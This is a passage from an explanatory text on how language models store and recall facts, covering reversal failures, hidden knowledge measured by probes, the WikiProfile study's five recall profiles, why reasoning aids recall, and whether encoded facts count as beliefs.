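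Training on both word orders largely removes the failure, as *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) confirms in a controlled study. Training on more text alone does not, because most facts appear rarely and may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained models on reversed text in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024).

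A model that can answer reverse questions may still be storing each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared training methods that let models answer such questions. On all three datasets where they could run the test, accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the first entity from the second. In the successful models, the representation of a fact was not especially close to that of its reverse, as if the two were stored separately. The researchers used small models and looked only for simple linear relationships, so the two representations could still be linked in a more complicated way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures also persist in diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text and do not work strictly from left to right.

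### Hidden knowledge

A model may also fail to produce an answer that its internal computations distinguish from the wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. To measure it, they pair each correct answer to a question with each wrong one and define

K = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / number of pairs

The score can come from the probabilities the model gives to its answers, or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. In one example the question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

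| Answer | Probability of producing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.465 |

The two correct answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The classifier scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1.

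The tests covered about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the classifier than with the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under a stricter count, the share was 7.2 per cent.

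Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on other questions, and it is too simple to contain many facts of its own, so their results show that the model's internal states carry information about which answer is correct. The results do not establish that the model can use this information, because someone else had to write down the correct answer and run the classifier. When the researchers used the classifier to choose among 1,000 answers generated by the model, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

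### Five profiles

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used models' answers to test whether they had stored a fact, because nobody outside the companies that built GPT-5 and Gemini 3 can read those models' internal states. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is one it stored but cannot recall. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

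Two tasks test whether a model has encoded a fact, such as that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, it reads the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The text recreates the context in which the model probably saw the fact during training, without giving the answer.

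Four questions test the model's knowledge of the fact, this time without a passage. Two direct questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist of Love and Money. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of another group. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. It passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The definitions are then:

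- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions.

The models took the questions both with and without thinking, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without thinking, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer from other facts. This gives five profiles:

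| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

They tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models:

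| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25 to 33 per cent. (The article's results section gives 26 to 34 per cent, which fits the table better.) In models built to reason, thinking recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encode but do not know directly. For GPT-5, it recovers 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points.

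Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Their figures for the Gemma family only partly support this. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. But the smallest model directly recalls only 6 per cent of the facts it has encoded, while the largest recalls 47 per cent. Larger Gemma models have more recall failures because they have encoded more facts.

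Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, which could have favoured Google's models, although a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample. The newest models in the study were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the percentages may be out of date.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. It directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to a failure to encode them, but on these figures the model had encoded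 most of them.

Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. Thinking raised these figures by 12 and 19 points, so the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

The disadvantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

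The findings of Lin and colleagues suggest another explanation. When a model is asked which band Paterson formed and given four options, including Love and Money, it can recall the bassist of each band, which requires only the forward fact. The encoding tasks also test only the forward fact, since they ask for Paterson after a passage about the band. If a model stores the two directions separately, it may fail some reverse questions because it never stored the reverse fact, even though the study counts these as failures to recall a stored fact.

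### How the definitions widen the gap

A model needs one success in two tasks to encode a fact, but four successes in four to know it. This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any task or question, whether or not the prompt includes the original passage, and that its results are independent of each other. Then it encodes

1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent

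of the facts and knows

0.9⁴ = 66 per cent

This looks like a serious failure of recall, although the model finds every question equally easy.

A model's results on different questions about the same fact are probably not fully independent. If a model that passed one question always passed the others, the gap in this example would vanish. But GPT-5's results in the two directions are close to independent. If they were fully independent, GPT-5 would pass all four questions for 0.829 × 0.74, or about 61 per cent, of the facts it encodes. It actually passes them for about 65 per cent, so requiring success in both directions lowers its score considerably compared with requiring success in only one.

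The same rule can exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. If a model had a 96 per cent chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 89 per cent chance for a rare one, it would count as knowing 85 per cent of popular facts and 63 per cent of rare ones, close to Gemini 3 Pro's results. Encoding would differ by only about 1 point, so a modest disadvantage on every question about rare facts would look like a problem specific to recall.

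Calderon and colleagues can defend both definitions. A single success is enough to show that the information is somewhere in the model, while a fact that the model can recall for only one form of the question is not much use. They also repeated the analysis with other pass marks and found the same pattern. But whatever the pass mark, a fact still counts as stored after one success in two, while recall requires four in four. A fairer measure of stored facts that the model cannot recall would compare the second encoding task with the closely worded direct question, since the main difference between them is the passage.

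The best evidence that models store facts they cannot recall is the effect of thinking before answering. Thinking adds nothing to the parameters, and the model has to pass the same four questions with or without it. Requiring the model to pass all four can magnify an improvement, but can't produce one if the model does no better on any question. Thinking also recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the model otherwise fails to recall, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of other facts. Part of that difference may arise because encoded facts are more likely to have narrowly missed the standard, for example by failing one of the four questions.

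Each WikiProfile question depends on a single fact. A model would have to recall three facts to solve CHAIN or CASES without the premises in the prompt. If it independently recalled each fact with a probability of 90 per cent, it would recall all three 73 per cent of the time, and would still have to draw a conclusion from them. At 65 per cent each, it would recall all three only 27 per cent of the time.

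### Why thinking helps recall

Thinking obviously helps with a problem that has several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help a model remember who played bass in a band. Calderon and colleagues found that models built to reason became more consistent with thinking. This cannot be explained only by thinking making the answers more varied, and so making one of them more likely to be correct by chance. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, instead became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts but less likely to be correct every time.

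Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two other explanations on models that can turn reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, most of which needed only one fact. With reasoning on, models could answer more questions at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly twice as many. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than the others.

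The first explanation is that the model simply needs more computation. It runs through its layers once for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier runs, so a longer text before the answer gives it more opportunities to compute. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." They repeated it until it was as long as the original reasoning, and then had the model answer. Accuracy rose compared with no reasoning:

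| Test | No reasoning | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.206 | 0.262 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.457 | 0.554 |

Reasoning mode alone does not explain the improvement. In that mode, the model did worse when given the sentence only once than when given the long filler, so the length itself mattered. In one case, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame had inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. It gave the correct answer, 2018, after its own reasoning, which contained no useful facts, and after the long filler, but it was wrong after the single sentence.

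On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but longer filler made them decline, and no amount helped as much as real reasoning. Much of the remaining benefit of reasoning comes from other facts that the model recalls along the way. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. When they gave the list to the same model with reasoning turned off, it did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length.

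In their example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it named the wrong person. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The crossword solver in the previous section might find "dreamt" similarly, by going through other words that end with the same sound.

This method depends on the recalled facts being true. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search and compared reasoning that contained only true facts with reasoning that contained at least one false one:

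| Test | Final answer correct, all facts true | Final answer correct, some fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions may lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. The difference was smaller, but still present, between attempts at the same question. Even that remaining difference doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an attempt that starts badly may produce both. A designer can use the link even if it isn't causal. Keeping only the attempts in which every recalled fact was true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, although checking the facts required a search engine.

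The filler and fact-list experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the best models in WikiProfile. Those newer models also recall more with thinking, but their results don't separate the effect of extra computation from that of related facts. A model also has to decide when thinking is worth the extra computation, as Protos did.

### Is a stored fact a belief?

Calling an encoded fact a stored belief assumes that language models have beliefs, and people disagree about this. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) remark that research on language models has no agreed definition even of knowledge.

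Stalnaker's account of belief as a capacity to act, which requires no list of sentences in the believer's head, offers one argument that language models believe facts they sometimes fail to recall. A model that gives Paterson's name in answer to differently worded questions, names his band, and uses the information when asked to write an article about the band does much of what a person with the belief would do. People often fail to think of a word they know, so failures of recall don't refute the argument. A model's results on WikiProfile also fit one of Elga and Rayo's access tables, with one row for completing the passage and one for each type of question.

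The main argument on the other side is that, as Berglund and colleagues point out, models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true. A model can complete a famous sentence from a novel as easily as one from an encyclopedia. If a false rumour were common in its training text, the model could pass the same encoding tasks for the rumour, and we would not want to say on that evidence alone that it believed the rumour. WikiProfile contains only facts that its makers consider true, so its encoding tasks cannot show whether a model accepts a statement or only stores it.

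Stalnaker's account also defines belief partly through desire, and it is unclear what desires, if any, a text-predicting program has. Beliefs normally come with related beliefs. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that Paris is in France. The hidden-knowledge study did not test for such connections.

The probabilities of a model's answers measure how likely it is to write each one, so they are not directly degrees of belief either. Gemma had a 0.761 chance of writing "BMW". The remaining probability was divided among other texts, including "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", which are two ways of giving the correct answer. To make a Dutch book against the model, a bookmaker would first have to get it to accept bets or state its probabilities for the facts themselves.

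The case that a model believes a fact is strongest when the model recalls the fact directly and then acts on it. The case is weaker for facts that the model produces only after the original passage, and weakest for facts that only a classifier can detect, because those may have no effect on what the model does. Facts of the second kind raise a further problem, because the models in WikiProfile usually said something false when recall failed. They almost always gave a definite answer, partly because the prompt asked for one, whereas the pump controller replied "I don't know" when it could not find an answer.

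Suppose a model completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson" but names the band's singer, James Grant, when asked directly who the bassist was. If both answers express beliefs, the model's beliefs are inconsistent as well as hard to recall. If only the first answer does, the model has a consistent belief that it failed to retrieve. One way to find out is to show the model both names and ask which is right. If it reliably picks Paterson, however the question is worded, the second answer was probably an error of recall.
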